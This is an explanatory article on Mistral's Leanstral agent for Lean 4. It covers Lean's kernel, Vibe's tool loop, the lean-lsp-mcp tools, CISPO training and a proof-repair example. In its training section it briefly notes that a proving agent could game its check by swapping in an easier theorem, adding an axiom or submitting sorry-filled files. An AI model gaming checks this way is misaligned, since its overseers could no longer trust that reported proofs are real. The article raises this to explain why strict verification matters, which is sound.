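# How Mistral's Leanstral agent works with the Lean 4 prover

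## Lean 4 and the release of Leanstral

Leanstral is a language model for writing definitions, formal statements and proofs in Lean 4, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The French company Mistral AI released it on 16 March 2026 and an improved version, Leanstral 1.5, on 2 July. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their weights, the numbers learned in training that they use to compute answers. In normal use Leanstral works as an agent. A program on the user's machine, Mistral Vibe, passes the model a task, carries out the file edits and commands it requests, and returns the results, including any error messages, so the model can try again if a proof fails.

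Lean's developers describe it as a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant lets people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Because Lean is both, a user can write a function and prove something about it in the same file. Mathematicians usually build new proofs on definitions and theorems from Mathlib, the main community library of formalised mathematics for Lean 4. Software engineers also use Lean. The Amazon Web Services team behind Cedar, a language for stating who may do what in a cloud service, verifies Cedar's core components in Lean and tests the Rust production code against the Lean version.

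### One small theorem

The factorial of a whole number n is the product of the numbers from 1 to n, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by convention. One of the examples on Lean's website is a proof that factorials are always positive. With the steps spread over more lines, it looks like this:

```lean
def factorial : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 1
  | k + 1 => (k + 1) * factorial k

theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < factorial n := by
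  intro n
  induction n with
  | zero => grind [factorial]
  | succ k ih => grind [factorial]
```

The lines under `def` define a function that takes a natural number and returns a natural number. The line beginning with `theorem` gives the theorem's name and, after the colon, its statement: for every n, zero is less than the factorial of n. Everything after `by` is the proof, which consists of tactics, commands that each carry out one step. After each tactic, Lean displays the goals, which are the statements that remain to be proved, each with the hypotheses available for proving it. The sign `⊢` separates the hypotheses from the statement.

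| Point in the proof | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| Before the first tactic | `⊢ ∀ n, 0 < factorial n` |
| After `intro n` | `n : Nat ⊢ 0 < factorial n` |
| After `induction n` | `⊢ 0 < factorial 0` and `k : Nat, ih : 0 < factorial k ⊢ 0 < factorial (k + 1)` |
| After `grind` in the case `zero` | `k : Nat, ih : 0 < factorial k ⊢ 0 < factorial (k + 1)` |
| After `grind` in the case `succ` | none |

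The tactic `intro n` fixes an arbitrary number n. Induction then splits the problem into proving the statement for 0 and proving it for k + 1 on the assumption, here named `ih`, that it holds for k. The tactic `grind` automatically searches for the rest of the argument, using the definition of the factorial. The case for 0 is nearly immediate because the factorial of 0 is 1. For k + 1, the definition turns the goal into a claim about the product of k + 1 and the factorial of k, both of which are positive. A person working in an editor sees the goals change as the cursor moves down the proof. An agent can get the same information from the language server, the Lean process that reports goals, errors and types at any position in a file.

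Suppose the author has the statement but no proof yet. Lean allows a placeholder:

```lean
theorem factorial_pos : ∀ n, 0 < factorial n := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this and prints a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. The placeholder can also stand for only part of a proof. An author might finish the case for 0, write `sorry` in the case for k + 1, and come back to it later. Large projects grow this way, and much of the work people give a proving agent is replacing each `sorry` with an actual proof.

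The placeholder `sorry` uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything and, according to the Lean reference manual, should not appear in a finished proof. In an exchange from the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (Miller and rzeta0, 2024), a beginner asks what stops one part of a very large proof from relying on a lemma that nobody has proved. Miller answers that a `sorry` always logs a warning, and that users treat it as an unfinished proof by convention. Logically, it is just an appeal to a very strong axiom.

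The finished version of `factorial_pos` gets no such warning because of what happens after the last tactic. Tactics are instructions for building a proof term, an expression that contains the whole argument in Lean's core language. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has the type the theorem states. The kernel, a small core of Lean, re-checks every finished proof in this way, and trust in Lean rests on it. According to the Lean manual, the kernel can be very small because the core language is much simpler than the one people write in. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, says that a dedicated amateur could write their own checker, though it would take more than an afternoon. When the kernel accepts `factorial_pos`, the user sees no error, and Lean adds the theorem to the facts that later proofs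 may use.

Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of how it was produced. *Tactics*, a chapter of the official Lean tutorial, proves one simple statement twice, first with five tactics and then with two, and both proofs produce exactly the same proof term. The kernel would treat that term no differently if a language model had written either proof after forty failed attempts. Wrong guesses take time, but they do not make the kernel accept a false proof.

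The file combines three separate pieces of work: the definition of the function `factorial`, a specification that formally states what the function must satisfy (here, that its values are positive), and a proof that it does. The kernel checks the proof against the definition and specification as written, but cannot check whether either matches what the author intended. If a programmer had carelessly defined `factorial` to return 1 for every input, `factorial_pos` would still be true and would be easier to prove. Positivity is therefore a poor specification of the factorial. A better one might state that the factorial of n equals the number of ways to order n objects, which the careless definition would fail at n = 2.

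This gap matters more when a machine writes the code. Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) built an application for supervising Lean agents, described in *Numina Fuse*, because Lean code can compile without meaning what its author intended, and because agents now write it faster than people can read it.

### What Mistral released

Mistral built Leanstral because human review limits the use of AI-written code where errors have serious consequences. A model can write code faster than an expert can review it. In its March announcement, Mistral AI proposed coding agents that also prove their programs correct against a strict specification, so that people state what they want instead of debugging what the machine wrote. A reviewer would read the specification and the definitions it relies on, but could skip the program and the proof because Lean's kernel would check the proof. This saves work only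 if the specification is strong enough to rule out a bad program, as positivity was not. It saves less if the model also writes the specification, since a person then has to judge whether it captures the intention.

The March release had three parts. Mistral published Leanstral's weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially. It added a Leanstral agent mode to Mistral Vibe, its command-line coding agent, which was then three months old. *Mistral debuts Vibe CLI agent and open-weight Devstral 2 models* (Sawers, 2025) describes Vibe as open source too. Mistral also opened a free endpoint, an address on its servers to which a user's program can send requests. This spared users from running a model with 119 billion parameters themselves, although only about 6.5 billion are active for any one token.

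Mistral offered the endpoint for a limited period to gather feedback and usage data, and put it in its "Labs" category. Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, Labs models are free and experimental, and the company may change them without notice and advises against using them in production. The policy also doesn't let users opt out of data collection, so anyone with confidential code had a good reason to prefer the weights.

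Mistral hosted neither version for long. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026), the official card of the March model, gives 30 June 2026 as the model's retirement date and version 1.5 as its replacement. Version 1.5 reached the endpoint that same day, two days before Mistral announced it, so the company's pages date it variously to 30 June and 2 July. According to Mistral AI's *Changelog*, the company scheduled version 1.5's retirement for 30 September when it released the model. It confirmed the date on 29 September without naming a successor, although it named one for the two other models it deprecated that day.

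When Mistral retires a hosted model, requests to it fail with an error. Mistral cannot disable downloaded copies of the weights, and the March weights are still available for download. Mistral AI's page for the newer weights, *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, lists the March weights as the base model of version 1.5. A user called mvid converted the March weights to a compressed format for Apple computers and published the result as *Leanstral 2603 MLX 5bit* under the same Apache 2.0 licence.

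In *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), the July announcement, Mistral AI calls the model "fully open-sourced". The company offers the weights, a free endpoint and FLTEval, its benchmark built from pull requests to the Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem, but describes the training only in outline. With the weights, a person can run Leanstral, train it further, compress it or build it into a product. Reproducing it would also require the training data and the training code. The lack of these hardly matters to someone who just wants proofs, because the kernel checks each proof regardless of how the model learned to write it. But outsiders who want to judge the model's ability cannot search the training data for the problems on which Mistral later tested it, so they have to trust the company's claim that a given problem was new to the model.

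### Was it the first open agent for Lean?

Mistral's description of the March model as "the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4" is hard to defend if taken literally. Liu, Zhou and colleagues had already published an agent for Lean, along with all its solutions, in January (*Numina-Lean-Agent*, 2026). They connected a general coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5, to a set of tools for Lean. One of these was lean-lsp-mcp, an add-on that gives AI agents access to the Lean language server. Mistral trained the March version of Leanstral to work with the same add-on, which dates from March 2025 according to the bibliography of *LAMP* (2026), another paper on Lean agents.

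Numina-Lean-Agent solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. It also worked with a mathematician and a Lean expert to formalise a research paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities. Together they produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks of intermittent work. During the project, the agent sometimes found that a statement it was trying to prove was wrong and revised it. It therefore helped write specifications as well as proofs, which is much of what Mistral means by proof engineering.

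Numina-Lean-Agent, however, relied heavily on other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran the agent, and one of its tools used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to draft and criticise proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The agent solved four of the twelve Putnam problems without that tool and eleven with it. It solved the last problem, A5, only after Liu and colleagues gave the problem's hardest lemma to a separate subagent, which first requested a hint from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The budget was about $50 for most problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for A5. Anyone who downloads Numina-Lean-Agent still has to pay all three companies to use their models.

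Liu and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement, since a better base model improves the agent without any training. They have a point, and general models have improved quickly. But the agent also depends on the model's provider. If Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.5, nobody can rerun the January experiments as they were. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded the March Leanstral can still run it, months after Mistral shut down its hosted copy.

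After making the claim, Mistral distinguishes Leanstral from systems that are "wrappers around large generalist models" and from those that work on isolated mathematical problems. With that qualification the claim is plausible. Leanstral may well be the first agent for work in whole Lean repositories to come with its own specially trained model that is free to download. Liu and colleagues, who had good reason to look for open competitors, complained in January that most agentic provers were closed-source. Mistral cannot claim the first open-source agent for Lean without that qualification, because Numina had already published one that used closed models, and only Leanstral's weights are open.

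## The model, its tools and its training

Mistral AI names Mistral Small 4 as the base model of its specialised Leanstral line. It released Small 4, a general-purpose model, on the same day as the first Leanstral. According to *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), Small 4 merges three earlier lines of models for step-by-step reasoning, images and coding agents. The March Leanstral and version 1.5 share Small 4's architecture, so the description of the network below applies to both.

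### Experts and routing

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result using a large block of weights. In an ordinary "dense" network, every token goes through all the weights. Small 4 and Leanstral are mixture-of-experts networks. Their layers have 128 smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of a single large one, and each token goes through only a few of them.

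A small component called the router picks the experts. In the usual design, it computes a score for each expert from the token's numbers x, keeps the experts with the highest scores, and converts those scores into mixing weights g. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs:

$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here T(x) is the set of four experts chosen for this token, and the extra term is a shared expert that processes every token. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a guide to running the parent model with the vLLM serving program, mentions this shared expert. The router makes a new choice for each token in each layer, so the word `induction` and the variable name after it may go to different experts. Training shapes the router and the experts together. Nobody assigns one expert to algebra and another to Lean syntax, and the way the experts divide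 the work need not match any human subject.

Leanstral uses four of its 128 experts for each token, or about 3% of them, but about 5.5% of its weights are active because every token also uses common parts such as attention and the shared expert. The published totals imply that these common parts hold roughly 2.9 billion weights and the 128 experts hold the other 116 billion. Four experts account for about 3.6 billion, which brings the active total to 6.5 billion. By a common rule of thumb, a network performs two arithmetic operations per active weight for each token, so Leanstral performs about 13 billion, against 238 billion for a dense network of the same size. This design reduces arithmetic but not memory, since any token may use any expert and all 119 billion weights still have to be in memory.

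Mistral AI's figures for the model's size vary slightly because of different ways of counting and rounding, and they don't indicate different networks. The March announcement called the model "Leanstral-120B-A6B", rounding the total up and the active part down. The name of the 1.5 weights includes "119B" and "A6B". For the parent model, Mistral AI counts 6 billion active parameters, or 8 billion with the embedding and output layers, which turn tokens into numbers and back.

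Low cost per token matters a great deal for an agent because it can use millions of tokens on a hard proof, most of them on failed attempts, whereas a chatbot may answer a question in a few hundred.

Both versions of Leanstral have a context window of 256,000 tokens, which is the most text the model can process at once. For version 1.5, Mistral AI recommends using no more than 200,000. The window has to hold the instructions, the files the model has read, its earlier attempts and Lean's output. When it fills up, Vibe replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. Users can turn the model's reasoning off or set it to high. On the high setting, which Mistral recommends for complex requests, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

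### One request, step by step

On its own, the network only produces text, which can be wrong. Mistral AI's model card for version 1.5 includes an example, apparently by accident, in a sample answer about state machines that the model wrote without tools. The model defines a counter that moves from n to n + 1 in one transition, then states that a single transition leads from 0 to every positive number and calls the proof trivial. The statement is false, because a single transition from 0 leads only to 1. Lean would have rejected any proof of it, but the model could not run Lean for this request.

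In the card's next example, the request includes a description of a tool called `lean_run_code`. This time the model responds with a tool call, which contains the tool's name and, in a fixed format, the code to run. The model cannot run anything itself, so Mistral Vibe normally runs the code and sends back the result.

Vibe was built for general coding, and most of its tools are not specific to Lean. According to the program's manual, Mistral AI's *Mistral Vibe*, a model can use it to read, write and edit files, search them for text, run shell commands, keep a to-do list, ask the user questions and hand part of the work to a subagent. Vibe also has an optional Lean agent mode with its own instructions for the model.

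Suppose a user has the theorem `factorial_pos` in a file, with `sorry` in the case for k + 1, and asks Leanstral to finish it. Vibe first assembles the model's input. This consists of the instructions for Lean mode, any project instructions the user has saved in a file named `AGENTS.md`, an overview of the project's files and their Git status, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, and the new request. The model reads all this, reasons, and requests a tool. Vibe runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. With lean-lsp-mcp installed, the rest of an invented but realistic session might go like this:

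| Leanstral's request | Result that Vibe sends back |
|---|---|
| `lean_goal` at the line with `sorry` | `k : Nat, ih : 0 < factorial k ⊢ 0 < factorial (k + 1)` |
| `lean_multi_attempt` with the tactics `exact ih`, `rw [factorial]` and `grind [factorial]` | For `exact ih`, a type error; for `rw [factorial]`, the new goal `0 < (k + 1) * factorial k`; for `grind [factorial]`, no goals left |
| `edit`, to replace `sorry` with `grind [factorial]` | Confirmation of the edit |
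| `lean_diagnostic_messages` for the file | No errors or warnings |
| No tool, only a closing message to the user | None; the loop ends |

The tactic `exact ih` fails because the hypothesis is about k and the goal is about k + 1. Rewriting with the definition of the factorial makes progress but doesn't finish the proof. On a harder theorem all three tactics would probably fail, and the model would use the error messages and remaining goals to choose its next attempt.

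*Vibe*, an outside description of the program's architecture based on its source code, explains the loop in more detail. Before each call to the model, Vibe checks the limits on turns and cost, and whether the history has grown long enough to need compaction. If the model requests several tools at once, Vibe runs them concurrently. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, whether or not Lean has accepted the proof. The model may check the file before its closing message, as in the table, but users should still compile the project themselves before relying on the result.

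Vibe also controls what the model may do on the user's machine by giving each tool a permission setting: always allow, ask, or never allow. If the user refuses a request, Vibe returns the refusal as the tool's result, and the model can try something else. Mistral's documentation is inconsistent about the default setting. According to the manual, the standard agent needs approval to run tools, but the documentation page *Vibe Code* says that Vibe asks before running shell commands and applies file edits without asking.

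Approving each step by hand is tedious when a proof takes hours, so Vibe has a `--yolo` option that approves everything automatically. Mistral recommends using it with care. A script that runs Vibe unattended can also limit the number of turns, the number of tokens or the price.

Mistral AI says it made no special changes to Vibe when it benchmarked the March model, so the results come from the program that users could install. Developers often test models in a harness that nobody else can run.

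### Tools for working with Lean

Leanstral can work with Vibe's basic tools alone. It can edit a file, run Lean's build command `lake build` in the shell and read the errors. A build shows whether a file compiles and where it fails, but it is a clumsy way to find out what remains to be proved halfway through a proof, or whether Mathlib already has a suitable lemma. Oliver Dressler wrote lean-lsp-mcp to give agents that information. It starts Lean's language server in the project and passes the agent's queries to it. The following are the main tools in the add-on's documentation, Dressler's *lean-lsp-mcp* (2025):

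| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `lean_goal` | The goals at a given line, before and after the tactic there |
| `lean_diagnostic_messages` | All errors, warnings and notes for a file, with their positions |
| `lean_hover_info` | The documentation and type of a name or expression |
| `lean_file_outline` | A file's imports and declarations, with their types but without the proofs |
| `lean_multi_attempt` | The goals and errors that each of several candidate tactics would produce |
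| `lean_run_code` | The output or error from a separate piece of Lean code |
| `lean_code_actions` | Edits that Lean itself suggests, such as the exact lemmas an automatic tactic used |
| `lean_local_search` | Matching definitions and theorems in the project and the standard library |
| `lean_leansearch`, `lean_leanfinder` | Mathlib theorems that match a description in ordinary language |
| `lean_loogle` | Theorems whose statements contain a given name or pattern |
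| `lean_state_search`, `lean_hammer_premise` | Theorems that may help with the current goal |
| `lean_profile_proof` | The time Lean spends on each line of a proof |
| `lean_verify` | The axioms a theorem depends on, and suspicious settings in the source file |

The search tools help with a very common error, which is using lemma names that don't exist. Mathlib's names follow conventions, so a language model can easily invent a plausible one. In one of Dressler's examples, an agent tries to rewrite a goal with `Nat.pow_sub`, and Lean reports that the constant is unknown. The prompt in *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, lists invented lemma names first among three mistakes behind most of the system's failures. It instructs the model to search for a name when in doubt and to prefer the Lean tools to the shell.

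`lean_multi_attempt` also saves work by letting the agent compare several tactics in one call and leave the file alone until one works. Otherwise, the agent would have to edit the file, have Lean check it, read the result and undo the edit for each tactic.

Several of the search tools send queries to public servers, most of which allow only three requests every 30 seconds, so an agent that searches constantly will reach the limit. `lean_state_search` sends the current goal to one of these servers, which matters to anyone who runs Leanstral locally to keep their code confidential. Dressler's documentation explains how to run some of these services privately.

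Other agents use the same add-on. In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) gave it to an agent that tries to prove that a rewritten optimisation problem is faithful to the original. The March Leanstral differs because Mistral AI designed its training to get the best performance with the add-on. In the July instructions for version 1.5, Mistral AI calls the add-on both "optional" and "highly recommended". The instructions also allow each Lean query ten minutes instead of Vibe's default of one, because Lean can take a long time to check a large file.

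### How much the special tools matter

Few comparisons isolate the effect of these tools, but *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) includes one. It used 60 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam competition problems stated in formal languages, with 20 each at easy, medium and hard levels. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet attempted each problem twice, with a limit of 300 seconds and 200 tool calls. It solved more problems with lean-lsp-mcp than with a server that could only run the compiler. A third set of tools, which the researchers had ported from their work on Rocq, another proof assistant, was cheapest and fastest but no more accurate than the compiler alone.

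This supports Mistral's advice, with some reservations. The time limit was short, which favours tools that give quick answers. Many Lean solutions to PutnamBench problems are public, so Sonnet may have seen some in training. The researchers also could not rule out that Anthropic had trained Sonnet on lean-lsp-mcp, as Mistral had trained Leanstral, in which case part of the advantage would come from familiarity with the tools.

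By November 2026, the mathematicians Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor reported finding such set-ups "largely unnecessary". *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, dated 20 November, describes their nine months of using language models to formalise their own papers. When they began in February and March, they had to design or call on special workflows, skills (reusable instructions for an agent) and MCP tools. They now offer a basic set of prompts for a paper of under 150 pages that relies only on Mathlib and its own content, though they still discuss skills as a way to improve the results.

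Their remark is about language models in general and is based on experience, not a controlled comparison. It also concerns only one kind of work, since the guide is for mathematicians who want to know that a particular result is correct and don't mind ugly Lean code. The search tools should help more with contributing to a shared library, where the agent has to find and reuse what is already there.

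The guide is still evidence against the idea that an agent needs special preparation to be good at Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) provides more evidence. It presents EasyProver, an agent built around a frontier model (one of the strongest general models) with no additional training. EasyProver solved nearly all the tasks in several established benchmarks of mathematics and program verification, and it proved 52.7% of a sample from a new and much harder set of statements about Rust programs. These results show that special training isn't necessary, but they don't show how much the tools matter, because EasyProver has a purpose-built harness.

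Neither result is a reason to remove lean-lsp-mcp from Leanstral. Mistral trained the March model to use the add-on, and that model activates only 6.5 billion parameters per token. A much stronger model may get a lemma's name right or keep track of a goal without the lookups Leanstral would need. Installing the add-on takes a few lines in a settings file, so a Leanstral user has little to gain by leaving it out. The argument for choosing a specialised model because general ones cannot do this work has weakened since March. Leanstral's price and open weights are now better reasons to choose it.

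### The training of version 1.5

In July, Mistral AI named three stages in the training of version 1.5: mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company did not define the first two, but the terms have fairly settled meanings. In mid-training, the model continues learning to predict the next token, using text chosen for its intended use, which for Leanstral presumably includes a lot of Lean. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers or working sessions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely.

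Lean suits reinforcement learning because it can score a proof without a human judge. Mistral used two training environments, in which the model acts and receives a score.

The multi-turn environment gives the model a theorem statement to prove or disprove. The model submits a proof, receives the compiler's messages and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. The option to disprove matters because formal statements are often slightly wrong. For example, the claim that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n is false in Lean, because subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so the left side is 1 when n = 0. A model that could only prove statements would use up its whole budget on this claim. Mistral's environment rewards the model for proving that the claim is false.

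Mistral describes success in this environment as a proof that compiles. A file containing `sorry` also compiles, so the environment presumably counts it as a failure. Otherwise, the model would soon have learned to submit only such files.

The code agent environment is closer to ordinary use. The model works in a file system, edits files, runs shell commands and queries the Lean language server for goals, errors and types. Its tasks include completing partial proofs in a repository and building the auxiliary lemmas they need. Some tasks run so long that the history has to be compacted several times, so the model also practices resuming work from a summary. At the end, Mistral uses a modified copy of SafeVerify to determine whether the model has proved the theorems on a given list. SafeVerify is a program that checks whether submitted code proves exactly the required statements.

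A strict final check is especially important in training. An agent that can edit any file can replace the theorem with an easier one, or add an axiom that makes the proof trivial. If such a trick earned a reward even occasionally, reinforcement learning would make it more frequent.

### How CISPO turns scores into learning

For the reinforcement learning, Mistral used an algorithm called CISPO, short for Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, where IS stands for importance sampling. The Chinese company MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on one of its own models. The algorithm starts by having the model make a group of G attempts at the same problem q. Each attempt o gets a reward R, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

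$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result A, called the advantage, is positive for attempts that did better than the group's average and negative for those that did worse. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a theorem, two succeed with reward 1, and six fail with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success gets more weight when fewer attempts in the group succeed. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the rewards are identical and the model has no difference to learn from, so the most useful problems are those it solves only some of the time.

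The next quantity corrects for stale data. Generating attempts is expensive, so the algorithm uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the model that wrote the attempts. For each token, the algorithm therefore computes the ratio between its probability under the current weights θ and its probability under the weights that produced it:

$$r_{i,t} = \frac{p_{i,t}(\theta)}{p_{i,t}(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

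Here p is the probability that the model gives to token number t of attempt i, given the problem and the tokens before it. CISPO limits this ratio to a fixed range, uses the result as a weight w, and maximises the objective J:

$$w_{i,t} = \operatorname{sg}\left(\operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\right)$$

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t} w_{i,t}\,A_i\,\log p_{i,t}(\theta)\right]$$

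Training changes the model through the logarithm at the end. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the weight w sets how strongly. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the algorithm treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number. N is the total number of tokens in the group, the sum runs over all of them, and 𝔼 is the average over problems and attempts.

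The older, widely used algorithm PPO also limits the effect of the ratio, but it clips the objective itself. Suppose that a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 1%, and that the first update raised this to 3%, making the ratio 3. If the upper limit is 1.2, PPO's objective is flat at this point, so the token contributes nothing to the remaining updates on that batch. CISPO with the same limit still pushes the token's probability up, with a weight of 1.2 instead of 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with CISPO every token continues to receive a learning signal, and the clipped weight only limits how strong it is.

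MiniMax found that the lost tokens included words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model changes course in its reasoning. MiniMax's model rarely used these words at first, so their ratios rose sharply after one update and PPO-style clipping then removed them. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so a token removed early missed most of the learning. A proving agent often has to change course after a failed attempt, so CISPO may help Leanstral by keeping these tokens, though Mistral has not published a test of this.

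MiniMax tested CISPO by training Qwen2.5-32B, another company's 32-billion-parameter model, on mathematical problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, CISPO matched the score of DAPO, a competing algorithm, in half the training steps. This is decent evidence that CISPO helps models reason about problems with short numerical answers, but weaker evidence that it helps agents that edit files for hours. Clipping also makes the updates slightly biased, which MiniMax accepted in exchange for more stable training. MiniMax set no effective lower limit on the ratio and tuned only the upper limit.

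Leanstral's architecture is probably another reason for choosing CISPO. According to the textbook, CISPO came from work on large mixture-of-experts models, where the ratios for single tokens are unstable. A small change in the weights can make the router send a token to different experts, and the token's probability may then jump. CISPO limits the effect of these jumps without discarding the tokens, so it suits a network with 128 experts.

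In this form of CISPO, every token in an attempt has the same advantage. If a session succeeds after the model follows three useless ideas, the algorithm reinforces those ideas along with the good one. This tends to average out over many attempts, because useless steps also appear in failures. But the signal is coarse, and it gets coarser as sessions get longer. Compaction makes assigning credit harder still, because the model finishes the task with a summary in place of its earlier history. In the July announcement, Mistral does not explain how it assigned credit across that break.

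### What Mistral left out

The July announcement has one sentence on the three stages and a paragraph on each environment. Mistral does not list the training data there or give the number of tokens or problems, the division of effort between the two environments, or the computing budget. It also leaves out the clipping limits, the number of attempts per problem and the exact rewards. MiniMax disclosed more about M1, reporting 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining and a three-week reinforcement learning run on 512 GPUs, which would have cost about $535,000 to rent.

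Mistral disclosed even less about the March model. In its March announcement, the company said it had trained Leanstral for realistic repositories and for lean-lsp-mcp, and promised a technical report on its approach, but it did not name the training stages or the algorithm. The July description is explicitly about version 1.5, so it is not evidence that the March model was trained in the same environments or with CISPO.

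This makes the improvement between the versions hard to explain. Mistral published no comparison in which it removed one stage or environment and measured the drop in performance, so nobody outside Mistral can tell whether CISPO, better data or more training caused it. Version 1.5 also started from the March weights, so an unknown part of its skill comes from the earlier training, about which Mistral has said almost nothing.

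## Repairing a proof that a new Lean version broke

The first demonstration in the March announcement is a repair. Lean changes often, and a script that compiled under one version may fail under the next even though its theorem is still true. A user of the question-and-answer site Proof Assistants Stack Exchange had asked about a script that stopped compiling in Lean 4.29.0-rc6, a release candidate (a trial version that precedes the official one). Mistral AI gave the question to the March Leanstral, which had not been trained on this version because it was too recent. Leanstral repaired the script by changing `def` to `abbrev`.

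The announcement quotes two fragments of the script: the line `def T2 := List Bool` and the pattern `(L2 n).length`, which the `rw` tactic could no longer find. The reconstruction below combines them and should fail for the same reason. The original script was surely longer, and its `L2` may have had a different type.

```lean
def T2 := List Bool

example (L2 : Nat → List T2) (n : Nat)
    (h : List.length (α := List Bool) (L2 n) = n) :
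    (L2 n).length = n := by
  rw [h]
```

The first line makes `T2` another name for `List Bool`, the type of lists of truth values. `L2` is a function that returns a list of such lists for each number n, and the hypothesis `h` gives the length of that list. The goal is the same statement. The tactic `rw [h]` should find the left side of `h` in the goal and replace it with the right side, which leaves n = n, and `rw` proves that automatically. Under Lean 4.28 it does. Under 4.29 the user gets a baffling message:

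```
Tactic `rewrite` failed: Did not find an occurrence of the pattern
  (L2 n).length
in the target expression
  (L2 n).length = n
```

The pattern appears on the screen, but it differs from the goal in an argument that Lean does not display. `List.length` takes two arguments, the list and the type of its elements. The type is an implicit argument, which Lean normally infers and hides. In `h` the hidden type is `List Bool`, and in the goal it is `T2`. This example writes the hidden type by hand, which few people would do. The mismatch more often arises when someone applies a lemma stated for `List Bool` to something built from `T2`.

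In *backward.isDefEq.respectTransparency*, a discussion among Lean users started by Wang (2026), Jeremy Tan posted a message of this form from a short Mathlib proof about lists. The two expressions looked identical until Tan hovered over them and saw that one contained the hidden length `l.length + 1` and the other contained `(a :: l).length`, the length of the list `l` with one element added in front.

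### Definitional equality and transparency

Two expressions are definitionally equal if Lean can show they are the same using its computation rules alone. One of these rules is unfolding, which replaces a defined name with its definition. For natural numbers, x + 0 is definitionally equal to x because this follows directly from the definition of addition. The equation 0 + x = x is also true, but it needs a proof by induction. `T2` is definitionally equal to `List Bool` because it unfolds to `List Bool`.

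Whether Lean notices depends on which part of Lean is looking. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Definitions*, the kernel may replace a defined name with its definition when it compares expressions. The elaborator, the part of Lean that turns the user's text and tactics into proof terms, is choosier. Definitions in a large library rest on long chains of other definitions, and a tactic that unfolded them all at every comparison would be hopelessly slow. So each definition has a reducibility level, and each comparison runs at a transparency setting that determines which levels Lean may unfold. The main levels are these:

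| Level | How to declare it | When the elaborator unfolds it |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible | `abbrev` or `@[reducible] def` | In nearly every comparison, including those made by `rw` and `simp` |
| Implicit-reducible | `@[implicit_reducible] def` | When comparing implicit arguments, and at more permissive settings |
| Semireducible | plain `def` | At the default setting, which ordinary type checking uses |
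| Irreducible | `@[irreducible] def` | Only at the most permissive setting |

Two one-line tests show where `T2` stands:

```lean
example : T2 = List Bool := rfl                    -- accepted
example : T2 = List Bool := by with_reducible rfl  -- rejected
```

`rfl` proves an equality when its two sides are definitionally equal. The first test runs at the default setting and succeeds. The second fails because it lets Lean unfold only reducible definitions, and `T2` isn't one. If `T2` is declared with `abbrev` instead of `def`, both tests succeed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026) shows the same contrast with a constant defined as 5, and says the usual fix is to mark the definition as reducible.

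The first test passed without explicit unfolding, so `T2` was already definitionally equal to `List Bool` when it was declared with `def`. Switching to `abbrev` changes only how readily the elaborator uses that equality. Mistral's announcement blurs this by saying that `def` "creates a rigid definition requiring explicit unfolding", while `abbrev` makes an alias that is "immediately definitionally equal" to the original type.

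### How `rw` finds its pattern

Imperial College London teaches beginners that `rw` works with syntactic equality, so the pattern must appear in the goal as written. For example, the hypothesis `x + 0 = a` cannot rewrite the `x` in the goal `x = b`, even though `x + 0` and `x` are definitionally equal. This is a good rule of thumb, but it does not explain why the `T2` script ever worked.

The actual procedure has two stages. First, `rw` goes through the parts of the goal and picks out those that have the same outermost function as the pattern, applied to the same number of arguments. This check is cheap and unfolds nothing. Only for these candidates does it run the more expensive test for definitional equality, which it does at a restrictive setting that leaves a plain `def` folded. In the `T2` example the only candidate is the term with `List.length`, and the comparison then goes through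 its arguments:

| Compared parts | Lean 4.28 | Lean 4.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Outermost function, `List.length` with two arguments | Same | Same |
| The list, `L2 n` with `L2 n` | Same | Same |
| The hidden type, `T2` with `List Bool` | Equal after unfolding `T2` | Different, because `T2` stays folded |

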